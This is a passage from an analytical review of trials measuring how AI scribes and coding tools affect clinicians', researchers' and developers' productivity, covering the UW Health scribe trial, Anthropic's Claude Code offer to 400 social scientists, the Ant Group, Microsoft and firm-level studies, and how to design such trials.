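UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, tested an AI scribe made by Abridge between August 2024 and March 2025. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to get access in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24 weeks. Those still waiting served as the control group.

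Participants used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, a much higher rate than at UCLA. UW Health had accepted only people who were willing to use it and had completed the training. It had also run a pilot beforehand to fix software problems. During the pilot, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after staff redesigned the template and retrained users. If the trial had started during those weeks, the drop in accuracy would have looked like an effect of the scribe.

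*Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that burnout scores fell by 20%, while professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, showed only a trend towards improvement. The slides also show the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion falling from 56% to 35%, but this seems to be a simple before-and-after comparison of everyone, so it lacks the protection of random assignment. By chance, the group that waited longest began with the worst burnout scores, averaging 2.74 compared with about 2.35 in the other two groups. The researchers' model adjusted for each person's usual level, which should remove most of that gap.

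Almost everyone completed the surveys, so missing answers are not a serious concern. But as at UCLA, participants knew when they had the scribe.

The time results depended on a few extreme values. The researchers scaled each person's time to an eight-hour day, so someone with one hour of booked visits who did half an hour of extra work would count as doing four hours. In the first analysis, the scribe cut work outside normal hours by 30 minutes a day. When Afshar and Baumann left out the top 3% of values, the saving fell to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. Time in notes was less sensitive to extreme values, with a saving of about 20 minutes a day after they removed the top 0.5%.

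UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* nevertheless advertises a saving of 30 minutes a day on documentation, and quotes a UW Health executive calling the trial's data "indisputable". Twenty minutes is the better figure, and it is fairly consistent with the result for Nabla. Nabla's 23 seconds per note would save about 8 minutes on a day with 20 visits. Wisconsin's practitioners used their scribe about 2.4 times as often, which would raise that saving to about 19 minutes.

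Afshar and Baumann checked the notes more closely than the UCLA team did. In an automated review, 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. In a sample of 6,110 notes, the diagnosis codes matched the text better when practitioners had used the scribe, scoring 6.87 out of 10 compared with 5.94 without it. But practitioners chose when to use the scribe, and may have typed the notes for their more complicated visits.

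Abridge could also update its software during the trial without telling anyone, so the scribe may have changed between week 2 and week 15. The researchers checked the logs every two weeks for sudden changes. They found no clear change over time in the scribe's effect on well-being, though 66 people were too few to detect a small change.

These are still among the best studies of AI scribes. A review of the wider research, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the UCLA trial as one of the two strongest. It also finds that the effect of scribes on burnout varies so much across studies that another hospital might see no benefit.

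### Why these control groups held

Alibaba and the two health systems could keep the tool from the control group because they controlled the software people worked in. Alibaba's assistant was a box in the chat window, and the company didn't display it to control workers. An AI scribe has to record patients and put the note into the hospital's records, so a doctor can't easily replace it with a personal app without breaking privacy rules. Developers barred from Copilot can switch to another AI tool without facing that obstacle.

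People in the control groups may still have used other software. Most of Taobao's customer-service workers worked from home, and neither Alibaba trial tracked whether they used other chatbots. But when several customers were waiting, copying messages into another program would probably have taken more time than it saved. Doctors in the control groups still had older aids. Before the Wisconsin trial, for example, 59% of participants used a dictation program called Fluency Direct.

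The timing also helped, because these tools were new to most participants and the control group, unlike METR's developers, did not have to give up something they relied on. The wait for access was also short. Alibaba gave its control workers the tool the day after each trial ended, and *NCT06792890*, the UCLA trial's registry record, describes the trial as a test before a planned rollout across the health system.

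Hospitals may soon find it harder to withhold a scribe. Afshar and Baumann report that 556 practitioners were using the scribe by January 2026. They interviewed ten people from the trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if UW Health took it away. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at another academic medical centre in which 160 clinicians switched between two scribes in random order. Like METR's pilot with two Claude models, this trial compares AI tools with each other, not with working unaided.

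## Claude Code for 400 social scientists

Unlike Alibaba, which could withhold its assistant from workers, researchers studying social scientists cannot stop them from buying a coding agent. The March 2026 trial described in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (published on 7 December 2026) therefore recruited social scientists who hadn't yet taken up an agent. The researchers offered Claude Code to 400 of them at random and left the others free to do as they liked. After six months, the people offered Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

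The trial tested a coding agent on quantitative social scientists, who write a lot of code to clean data and run statistical tests but whose final product is a paper.

In their recruitment notice, Lyttelton and Wilmers described the trial as a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of how AI tools were changing research. They invited anyone from third-year doctoral students to full professors who worked with quantitative data and had an empirical paper from the past six months. Respondents earned a $10 gift card for the first survey, which took about eight minutes.

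*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team recruited 1,208 eligible researchers in the United States and Canada. Of these, 248 already used coding agents, and the team followed them separately. It randomly assigned the other 960 to a treatment group of 400 and a control group of 560. The treatment group got two free months, worth about $200 in total, of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code. The team surveyed both groups again after three and six months, and it had registered its outcomes in advance.

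### Recruiting people who had not adopted

METR's second trial had struggled because developers refused to work without AI, as Becker and colleagues reported. In this trial, nobody had to give anything up, and even the control group could start using an agent, so people had little reason not to take part.

Because the trial left out people who already used coding agents, its result describes those who were slow to adopt them. The people who expected most from agents had probably started already. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a report on the trial's first survey, found that 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, compared with 25% of political scientists and about 5% of researchers in education, public health and communication. Leaving out users therefore removed many economists. The trial can't show whether agents would have helped the 248 excluded users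 more than the participants, perhaps because their work suited the tool, or less, perhaps because they were already quick at coding.

The participants were also volunteers who had answered a notice offering Claude Code, and Anthropic expects them to be more optimistic about AI than people who ignored the notice. They were curious enough to sign up for a free agent but did not already use one regularly. This is a narrow group, though it may be roughly the one a university would reach by offering licences to its staff.

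The team counted people as having adopted agents only if they worked with one from the command line more than once a week. Someone who tried Claude Code twice a month, or who used agents only through a general desktop app, would count as a non-user.

This way of recruiting gets harder to repeat as more researchers adopt coding agents. Anthropic found that regular use among surveyed researchers rose from 20% in March to 40% in October 2026. A team repeating the trial in October would have had to recruit from the other 60%, which presumably included more people who had looked at agents and decided against them. A different result could then reflect the change in participants as well as any change in the tool.

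### More projects, but perhaps more papers too

The table shows the randomised comparison alongside one between people who had adopted agents on their own and people who had not. The figures are from Faisal.

| Outcome | Offered Claude Code, compared with control group | Voluntary adopters, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers | +3.5% submitted or posted (−6.4% to +14.5%) | +27% posted |
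| Quality score from an AI grader | No significant difference | +0.28 standard deviations |

In the first survey, agent users had started about 0.25 more projects than other researchers over six months, a difference Anthropic puts at around 10%. That implies a usual rate of about 2.5 projects in six months. If the control group kept to that rate, a 14% rise is about one extra project for every three people.

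The data are too imprecise to show that Claude Code helps people start research but not finish it. If the interval for papers is the usual 95% one, it implies a standard error of about 5%, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in papers only if the true rise was about 15% or more. A 14% rise in papers, matching the rise in projects, lies just inside the interval. Faisal gives no interval for projects, but if that estimate is about as precise, the interval is roughly 3% to 26%, and the difference between the 14% rise in projects and the 3.5% rise in papers could be due to chance.

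### What the small gaps in AI use imply

The treatment group used AI a little more than the control group. Anthropic reports that 34% of the treatment group used AI for cleaning data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks (rerunning an analysis in different ways to see whether the result holds). About 330 people in the treatment group and 440 in the control group answered the last survey, so a simple comparison has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The gap for analysis is therefore only just distinguishable from zero.

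The gaps are small partly because the control group was taking up AI anyway. If regular use of agents rose from 20% of all participants in March to 40% in October, and the early users carried on, about a quarter of the original non-users must have become regular users. Some of them did so without help from the trial. According to Faisal, 14% of the control group paid for Claude Max themselves.

The free subscriptions also lasted only two of the six months. Afterwards, 31% of the treatment group paid to keep Claude Max, and the rest may have moved to another agent, gone back to a chatbot or stopped. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering people two free months in a year when many of them were going to try an agent sooner or later, not the effect of six months with Claude Code compared with six months without AI.

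Dividing the 14% by the gap in AI use gives an implausibly large effect of use. With the largest gap, 11 points, the effect would be 127%, meaning that AI more than doubles the number of projects a person starts. The division assumes that the offer mattered only to people who would otherwise have done the task without any AI. But judging by the first survey, well over half of the non-adopters had already used a chatbot to write code. Someone who switched from copying code out of ChatGPT to letting Claude Code run the whole analysis counts as an AI user either way, so the switch adds nothing to the gap, even though it may have changed their work a lot. A better divisor would be the difference between the groups in regular use of agents over the six months.

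### Why adopters' higher output shows little

The 248 voluntary adopters look far more productive than everyone else, but they differed from the rest before the tool could have helped them, as did the developers who chose Copilot at NAV IT. In the first survey, people with typically male names had adopted agents at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use agents than researchers elsewhere. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors.

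The team could adjust for career stage and discipline, but not for ambition, a light teaching load or recent access to a good dataset.

The dates in the first survey give a stronger reason for doubt. It covered output over the previous six months, roughly September 2025 to early March 2026. After adjusting for discipline and career stage, Anthropic found that agent users had posted around 75% more working papers than other researchers in that period. But Anthropic dates the surge of discussion about Claude Code to late December 2025. An agent installed in January can't have contributed to a paper posted in October, and even the papers posted in February mostly rested on months of earlier work. The report doesn't give each person's start date, but if many of them started using agents that winter, much of their lead must have existed already.

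The smaller randomised estimate doesn't prove this, though, because the 3.5% is the effect of an offer, while the 27% describes people who chose to use agents regularly. If regular use raised papers by 27%, and the offer raised the share of regular users by 13 percentage points, the effect of the offer would be 0.13 × 27%, or 3.5%. So the trial is compatible with a large benefit for users, but also with none. We can't tell which is true from the adopters' record, because it mixes the benefit of the tool with the effects of every other difference between adopters and non-adopters.

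### Papers take longer than six months

A research project goes through data collection, analysis, writing and usually several rounds of comments before anyone posts a paper. Most papers that participants finished between March and September 2026 must therefore have come from projects already under way before the trial. Claude Code could speed up the last steps of those projects, such as robustness checks, but the extra projects it led people to start had little chance of becoming papers by September. Faisal reports that the researchers make the same point about their result.

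This delay also affects *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026), a non-randomised study of 11,718 economics working papers. The share of papers thanking a human research assistant fell only from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. Wallsten warns that the newest tools may not have affected the results yet, because papers appear after the research is done and people take years to learn what a new tool can do.

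When the final outcome takes a long time, researchers can count an earlier step instead, in this case projects started. This works only if the extra projects are as likely to succeed as the usual ones. If the control group starts 100 projects and finishes 50, a treatment group that starts 114 and finishes half of the extra 14 will produce 57 papers, a rise of 14%. But an agent makes it easier to try ideas that would not have seemed worth the trouble before. If people finish only a fifth of the extra projects, the number of papers rises by about 6%. If the new projects take time away from old ones, it may not rise at all.

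The team could follow the same people for another two years. The groups would still be comparable because they were assigned at random, and the extra projects would have time to become papers or be abandoned. But the difference in use of agents would probably keep shrinking as the control group caught up. A later survey would therefore measure the value of a head start in 2026, while a university deciding whether to pay for agents every year needs to know the value of continued access. A longer period of free access would have helped more, although the control group could still have bought its own.

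### Self-reports and an AI grader

All the trial's outcomes were self-reported. Submitting or posting a paper is a definite event, so people are unlikely to report it badly wrong, but a "project started" is vaguer. A researcher who once spent a week on some data before calling it a project might get first results in an afternoon with Claude Code and count that. The treatment group also knew that it had received a free tool and that the study was about AI and research. Random assignment doesn't protect against either problem, and both would increase the reported number of projects started, which is the outcome that rose.

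Missing answers are a smaller worry. Six months in, 82% of the treatment group and 79% of the control group responded, even though the control group was rewarded with further gift cards and the treatment group with its subscription. If the extra three people in every hundred had started twice as many projects as the rest, they would have raised the treatment group's average by less than 4%, well short of 14%. Similar response rates don't guarantee that similar people responded, but nothing here resembles the losses in the diary trial.

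To measure quality, the team had Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's own models, score papers on six dimensions. A model might give higher scores to writing or analysis that another version of itself had helped produce. Such a bias would raise the treatment group's scores, so it could explain why that group scored no better only if the true quality of its papers had fallen. It could also explain part of the adopters' lead of 0.28 standard deviations.

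The lack of a difference is still weak evidence that agents leave quality unchanged. If everyone who answered the last survey had a paper to grade, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. With fewer papers, the chance would have been lower. Many of the papers would also have been largely complete before their authors opened Claude Code. Human reviewers who didn't know which group each paper came from could have checked a sample of the scores to show at least whether the grader could tell a good paper from a poor one.

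### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, donated the accounts, funded the trial jointly with the Gates Foundation and published the findings. Despite this commercial interest, its short summary gives the lack of extra papers alongside the 14%. Registering the outcomes beforehand left less room to pick the most favourable one.

The offer raised the share of people who paid for Claude Max from 14% to 31%. People who pay for a tool presumably find it useful, but METR's developers also liked a tool that was slowing them down, so the payments are weak evidence of higher output.

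All three of the trial's authors also worked on Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published a month earlier, which includes scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. The estimated speed-up with current technology was about twofold in computational fields, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The trial's interval for papers has an upper limit of 14.5%. Both figures can be right because a scenario can assume that people use the tools widely and well, whereas many people in the trial hardly changed how they worked. The trial is a much better guide for a university considering giving out two-month subscriptions.

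## Studies of company rollouts without random assignment

Many companies have given coding agents to all their developers, so researchers studying these rollouts can't choose which developers get them. They have to use people or firms that started late or never started as the comparison group. This loses the protection that random assignment gives against unmeasured differences. But researchers can study recent agents in ordinary use, follow whole firms, and sometimes see whether the extra code becomes a product, which the trials so far have offered little chance to do.

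### Four numbers from Ant Group

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among users with the change among non-users. Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper on programmers at the Chinese company Ant Group. In September 2023, some of the programmers got CodeFuse, an assistant that suggests code. The table shows the average logarithm of the lines of code each programmer produced in two weeks.

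| Group | Six weeks before | Eight weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 programmers with CodeFuse | 6.46 | 6.79 | +0.33 |
| 884 programmers without it | 6.44 | 6.24 | −0.20 |

The group without CodeFuse wrote less code after September, partly because of a week-long public holiday in October. The other group had the same holiday, so the method assumes that its output would also have fallen by 0.20 without the tool. The estimated effect is therefore

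$$0.33 - (-0.20) = 0.53$$

Gambacorta and colleagues interpret this difference of 0.53 in logarithms as a rise of about 53%. But differences in logarithms approximate percentage changes only when they are small. Since $e^{0.53}$ is about 1.70, the rise is closer to 70%.

The calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Suppose the departments with CodeFuse had a deadline in October, so their output would not have changed without the tool, despite the holiday. The true effect would then be 0.33. Researchers can check whether the groups had similar trends before the rollout, but not whether something else affected only one of them when the tool was introduced.

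Ant Group did not assign CodeFuse at random, although the paper calls the study a field experiment and describes the 1,219 programmers as a random sample. Everyone who had CodeFuse worked in two departments, and everyone else worked in other departments. In slides for a keynote speech, Gambacorta more accurately calls the study a "quasi-experiment". The researchers matched users with non-users who had similar experience, seniority and earlier output, and got an estimate of 55%. Matching can't remove the effect of a product launch or a new manager in one department, and with only two departments such events are unlikely to average out.

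The estimate may also depend heavily on people who wrote no code. The lowest value in the data is 0, which presumably represents them, while programmers who wrote code probably averaged about 7. If an extra 5% of the CodeFuse group went from writing no code to writing a normal amount, the group's average would rise by 0.35, slightly more than the increase in the table.

### Microsoft's command-line agents

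Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of 5 to 11 January 2026. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures what command-line agents added.

For comparison, the researchers randomly split engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and calculated each group's average daily output. They used data from the previous 15 months to model how the adopters' output moved with these averages. With this model, known as a synthetic control, they predicted how many pull requests the adopters would have merged between January and April without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but both figures are too imprecise to show whether it was shrinking.

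The researchers then reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025. This placebo test found a change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so the adopters were not clearly pulling ahead that autumn. But they may have started using an agent in January because they were beginning a project with a lot of code to write.

The choice of comparison group could also inflate the result. An engineer who went on long leave in February, or moved to a job with less coding, would merge fewer pull requests and have little reason to try an agent. Such engineers were therefore more likely to be in the comparison group, which consisted of those who never used one, and this would lower the prediction for the adopters. The placebo test can't detect this problem because the researchers included only people who had been merging code before the rollout.

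In a separate analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. This method avoids comparing different people, but engineers can both use agents more and produce more in busy weeks. The researchers treat the result as an association and note that weeks of heavy use may also have contained lighter tasks.

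They also found a gain of 25% for the weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% for the weeks when they used Claude Code. Engineers chose their tools and may have used them for different work, so the difference doesn't show that Copilot CLI is the better tool. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

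That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, including the pressure to meet the target. Developers started using AI in different months, which let He and colleagues separate out its effect. They lined up each developer's record by starting month and compared the change in output with that of colleagues in the same calendar month. Anything that affected everyone equally, such as the order itself, cancels out. Their main estimate is that AI had raised adopters' output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Of that, about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest as they used it more.

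The gain from further use is uncertain, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because developers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written code. They are more confident in the direction of the gain than in its size.

The average gain after adoption also depends on the statistical method. The standard method gives a gain of 22%, or 42% if it allows for a single company-wide shift in June 2025 instead of separate changes each month. This method compares later adopters partly with developers who adopted earlier, which distorts the estimate if the earlier adopters' output is still growing because of AI. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

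By spring 2026, hardly any non-users were left for comparison. In March and April, only 36 developers had a month with no recorded AI use. About a third of the people classed as never having adopted AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, so the estimated gain is probably too small.

He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level, depending on how much of the shared rise in early 2026 AI caused. The true figure could be below 1.5, because that lower limit relies on the uncertain gain from accumulated use.

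Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But AI may write longer code for the same job, so larger pull requests don't necessarily contain more useful work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

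### Code review as a bottleneck

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company coped mainly by having people read less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is some reassurance about quality. But the researchers had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and such problems can take months to appear.

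Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for the same bottleneck in 718 firms. They used records from January 2021 to March 2026 from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted later or not at all. They argue that security checks, legal approval and pilots delay adoption at some firms more than others for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

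Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised a firm's pull requests by 23% and its lines of code by 30%. Earlier assistants raised pull requests by 5%, which was not statistically significant. With agents, however, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. Resolved issues, the tasks in a firm's planning software that close once the code is in use, didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

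This is good evidence that much of the extra code does not quickly become finished work. Counting issues would miss a gain if teams put more work into each one, but Chen and Stratton estimated how long each issue should take an engineer and found no change in the average. The result could still be biased if firms bought agents just as they started difficult new products, which would produce a lot of code and few finished tasks for a while. That could happen if firms chose their purchase dates deliberately, but not if the dates differed only because some purchases took longer to approve.

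Studying whole firms has an advantage over randomising individual developers when those developers share reviewers. If half of a team gets an agent and sends the reviewers much more code, the whole team's pull requests wait longer. A comparison within the team would understate that delay, or even make the control group's longer waits look like a benefit of the agent.

### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed developers' public GitHub projects from writing code to releasing software. Because people who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately, they paired each adopter with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how the two changed over the following 30 weeks.

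The table shows the rise at each step 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The agents in the middle column, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer supervises. The last column shows the predictions for autocomplete from the researchers' bottleneck model.

| Output | Autocomplete (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Model's prediction for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | Starting point |
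| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

In the model, each step combines the output of the previous one with human work that AI has not made faster. If output at one step is multiplied by $g$, output at the next is multiplied by

$$\left(0.75\,g^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

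Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting in 1.54 gives the figure for commits, and each later figure in the column is calculated from the one before it. Demirer and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is not independent evidence for the model. But the model shows how strong a bottleneck would have to be to produce this pattern. In the model, even if AI could write unlimited code, the number of files would rise by only 59%.

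Supervised agents raised it by 187%, which the researchers attribute to agents also helping with the later steps. If so, the bottleneck may ease as tools take over more of the process. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers expect this.

The study's headline result is that AI raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Both figures are sums of separate estimates. The figure for commits combines 36% for autocomplete, 109% for supervised agents and 34% for agents that work unattended, while the figure for releases combines 10% and 20%. The study did not follow one group of developers from no AI to all three tools.

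The 180% figure also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% rise. Less active developers had much larger percentage gains. For the most active quarter of developers, the same calculation gives about 90%, which is probably a better guide for a company with full-time programmers.

Some of the drop between commits and releases may arise because the figures cover different people. The release estimates include only the small minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among developers with different levels of activity, so the difference in samples is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

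The researchers checked how much of the gains the timing of adoption could explain by applying their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. They found 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real effect of Docker, so 23% is a rough upper limit on the bias from timing, far below the 109% for supervised agents.

The researchers also regard their autocomplete results as consistent with the randomised trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, but the agreement is loose. The trials found a 26% rise in pull requests, which fell to 6% when the analysis did not use random assignment. The researchers' own estimate of 11% is within the trials' wide interval for pull requests. Their 36% rise in commits, however, is above the trials' estimate of 14%, whose interval ends at about 33%. The developers were different, so both sets of figures could be right.

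Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Without a comparison group, these trends can't show how many of the apps exist because of AI. They also exclude software that firms sell to other businesses, such as the products of the company that ordered its output doubled.

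## Choosing what to randomise and keeping the groups apart

Researchers who can assign a tool at random still have to decide what to randomise and how to keep the control group from using AI. The table compares the main trials. Results are effects of having access to the tool unless marked "for users" in the last column.

| Participants | Tool and dates | What chance decided | AI use in the control group | Outcome and result |
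|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork freelancers | GitHub Copilot, May–June 2022 | Person | ChatGPT not yet released | Time on a set task: 55.8% less |
| ANZ Bank engineers | GitHub Copilot, June–July 2023 | Which week each person used it | Unknown | Self-reported time on puzzles: 42% less |
| Google engineers | Three coding features, June–July 2024 | Person | Features switched off | Time on a set task: 21% less (not significant) |
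| Microsoft developers | GitHub Copilot, September 2022–April 2023 | Person or team | Ten early users; other tools untracked | Pull requests: 27% more for users |
| Accenture developers | GitHub Copilot, July–December 2023 | Person | One early user; other tools untracked | Pull requests: 18% more for users (not significant) |
| Electronics manufacturer's developers | GitHub Copilot, September–October 2023 | Team's date of access | 24 early users; other tools untracked | Pull requests: 54% more for users (not significant) |
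| Engineers in the diary trial | GitHub Copilot, summer 2023 | Person | A quarter admitted using AI | Six telemetry measures: no significant effect |
| Office workers in 66 firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot, September 2023–October 2024 | Person, within each firm | Some obtained licences; ChatGPT available | Time on email: 1.3 hours a week less |
| Alibaba customer service | Reply assistant, January–February 2024 | Person | Other chatbots untracked | Chat length: 1.1% less |
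| Alibaba customer service | AI agent, August 2024 | Person | Other chatbots untracked | Chat length: 3.1% less |
| UCLA doctors | Two AI scribes, November 2024–January 2025 | Person | Privacy rules discourage substitutes | Time per note: 1.7% less (not significant) and 9.5% less |
| Wisconsin practitioners | Abridge scribe, August 2024–March 2025 | Person's date of access | Privacy rules discourage substitutes | Time on notes: about 20 minutes a day less |
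| Open-source developers | Mostly Cursor, February–June 2025 | Task | About 6% of recorded no-AI tasks | Time per task: 19% more |
| Open-source developers | Coding agents, from August 2025 | Task | Many held tasks back instead | Time per task: 18% less (returning) and 4% less (new), neither significant |
| Social scientists | Claude Code, March–September 2026 | Person offered two free months | 14% bought the subscription | Projects started: 14% more; papers: no clear change |

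### People, teams, tasks or dates

Most of these trials randomised individuals, which is the easiest option for a company that hands out licences by name. This works well when people do their jobs separately, but when they work together, one person's tool can affect a colleague in the other group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to choose a unit of assignment that matches the way people affect one another. For example, if developers mostly affect their own teammates, researchers would assign whole teams.

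Spillover can make a tool look worse or better than it is. If someone with Copilot shares what they learn from it with a colleague who doesn't have it, the colleague improves and the measured effect shrinks. Shared reviewers can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten developers each merge 10 pull requests a month, and five of them get an agent that lets them write enough for 12. The extra code slows down review, so everyone merges one fewer than they otherwise would. The five with the agent now merge 11 each and the others 9, so the trial shows a gain of 22% even though the team still merges 100 a month in total.

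In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, licences were too scarce for much spillover. For the median worker, only 11.9% of close colleagues had one. Dillon and colleagues found little sign that the habit spread. Having that share of licensed colleagues, rather than none, predicted an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks in which a worker used Copilot. They also found that Copilot users were more likely to use it in Teams at firms where take-up was high, and suggest that it may be more valuable in meetings when several people use it together.

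Randomising tasks gives much more precise results for the same number of people, because each person works both with and without the tool. It suits separate jobs that take an hour or two, but it suits agents less well if they change how someone organises a whole week, since a developer can't easily switch between ways of working from one day to the next. Participants also have to give up AI for part of their work, which many developers were unwilling to do in METR's second trial.

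Managers accept randomised dates of access more readily, since everyone gets the tool soon, but the comparison ends when the last group gets access. The electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to a sixth of its teams each week. Even if everyone had started using it immediately, this would have given about as much information as a four-week trial with developers split evenly between two groups. The Wisconsin trial left six weeks between its three groups, which by the same calculation was equivalent to about 11 weeks of an evenly split trial. Neither schedule allows much time to see what people do with a tool after months of practice.

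### The cost of assigning teams

Randomising whole teams instead of individuals reduces spillover between the groups but makes the results less precise. Teammates share a manager, a codebase and deadlines, so their output tends to change together. If a project stalls, everyone on it produces less, and under team assignment they are all in the same group.

The loss depends on the team size, $m$, and on the correlation between teammates' output, $r$. This correlation is 0 if teammates are no more alike than any two developers and 1 if their output is identical. With $n$ people in the trial,

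$$\text{equivalent number of independent people} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Microsoft assigned 1,130 of its developers by team, with an average of 6.2 per team, and another 616 individually. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' outcomes, the 1,130 developers provide as much information as 1,130 / (1 + 5.2 × 0.1), or about 740, assigned individually. Adding the other 616 gives the trial of 1,746 developers an effective sample size of about 1,360.

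That is a small loss in exchange for less spillover, but it grows quickly with the size of the unit. If Microsoft had assigned the same 1,130 people in departments of 50, they would have provided only as much information as about 190 independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, even a very large department provides no more information than ten independent people. A company that wants to test department-wide effects therefore needs many departments, and adding staff to the same few hardly helps.

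### How many developers are enough?

Before the trial, Microsoft's developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. A 10% rise would be 0.086 pull requests, which is tiny compared with the usual variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it from a single week of data, a trial would need this many developers in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.49^2}{0.086^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

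The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation assumes that researchers assign people individually, everyone in the treatment group uses the tool, and nobody in the control group does. If the gap in use between the groups were 50 percentage points instead of 100, the same tool would raise the treatment group's output by only 5% relative to the control group's. Halving the difference in output quadruples the number of people needed, to about 19,000 per group.

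Following developers for longer reduces that number, but not in proportion to the extra weeks, because a developer who completes few pull requests in one week will probably complete few in the next. If the correlation between any two weeks of a developer's output were 0.4, following everyone for 26 weeks would cut the requirement from 4,700 per group to about 2,000. If the weeks were uncorrelated, it would fall to about 180.

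Past data help much more, because researchers can subtract each developer's average pre-trial output from their output during the trial, which removes lasting differences between people. In the same example, 26 weeks of past data would reduce the required sample to about 220 developers per group.

The real gain is smaller, because people change projects and old records become a poor guide to their current work. Cui and colleagues had about 760 Microsoft developers in each group, 29 weeks of trial data and months of earlier records. Their standard error for the effect of access was 3.83 percentage points, compared with about 8.9 for a single week with no past data. The additional data improved precision about as much as having five times as many developers would have. Even so, a trial like this would need almost 900 developers per group to reliably detect a 10% effect of access. Copilot adoption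 differed between the groups by an average of only about 18 percentage points over those weeks, so the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of use only if that effect was at least about 60%.

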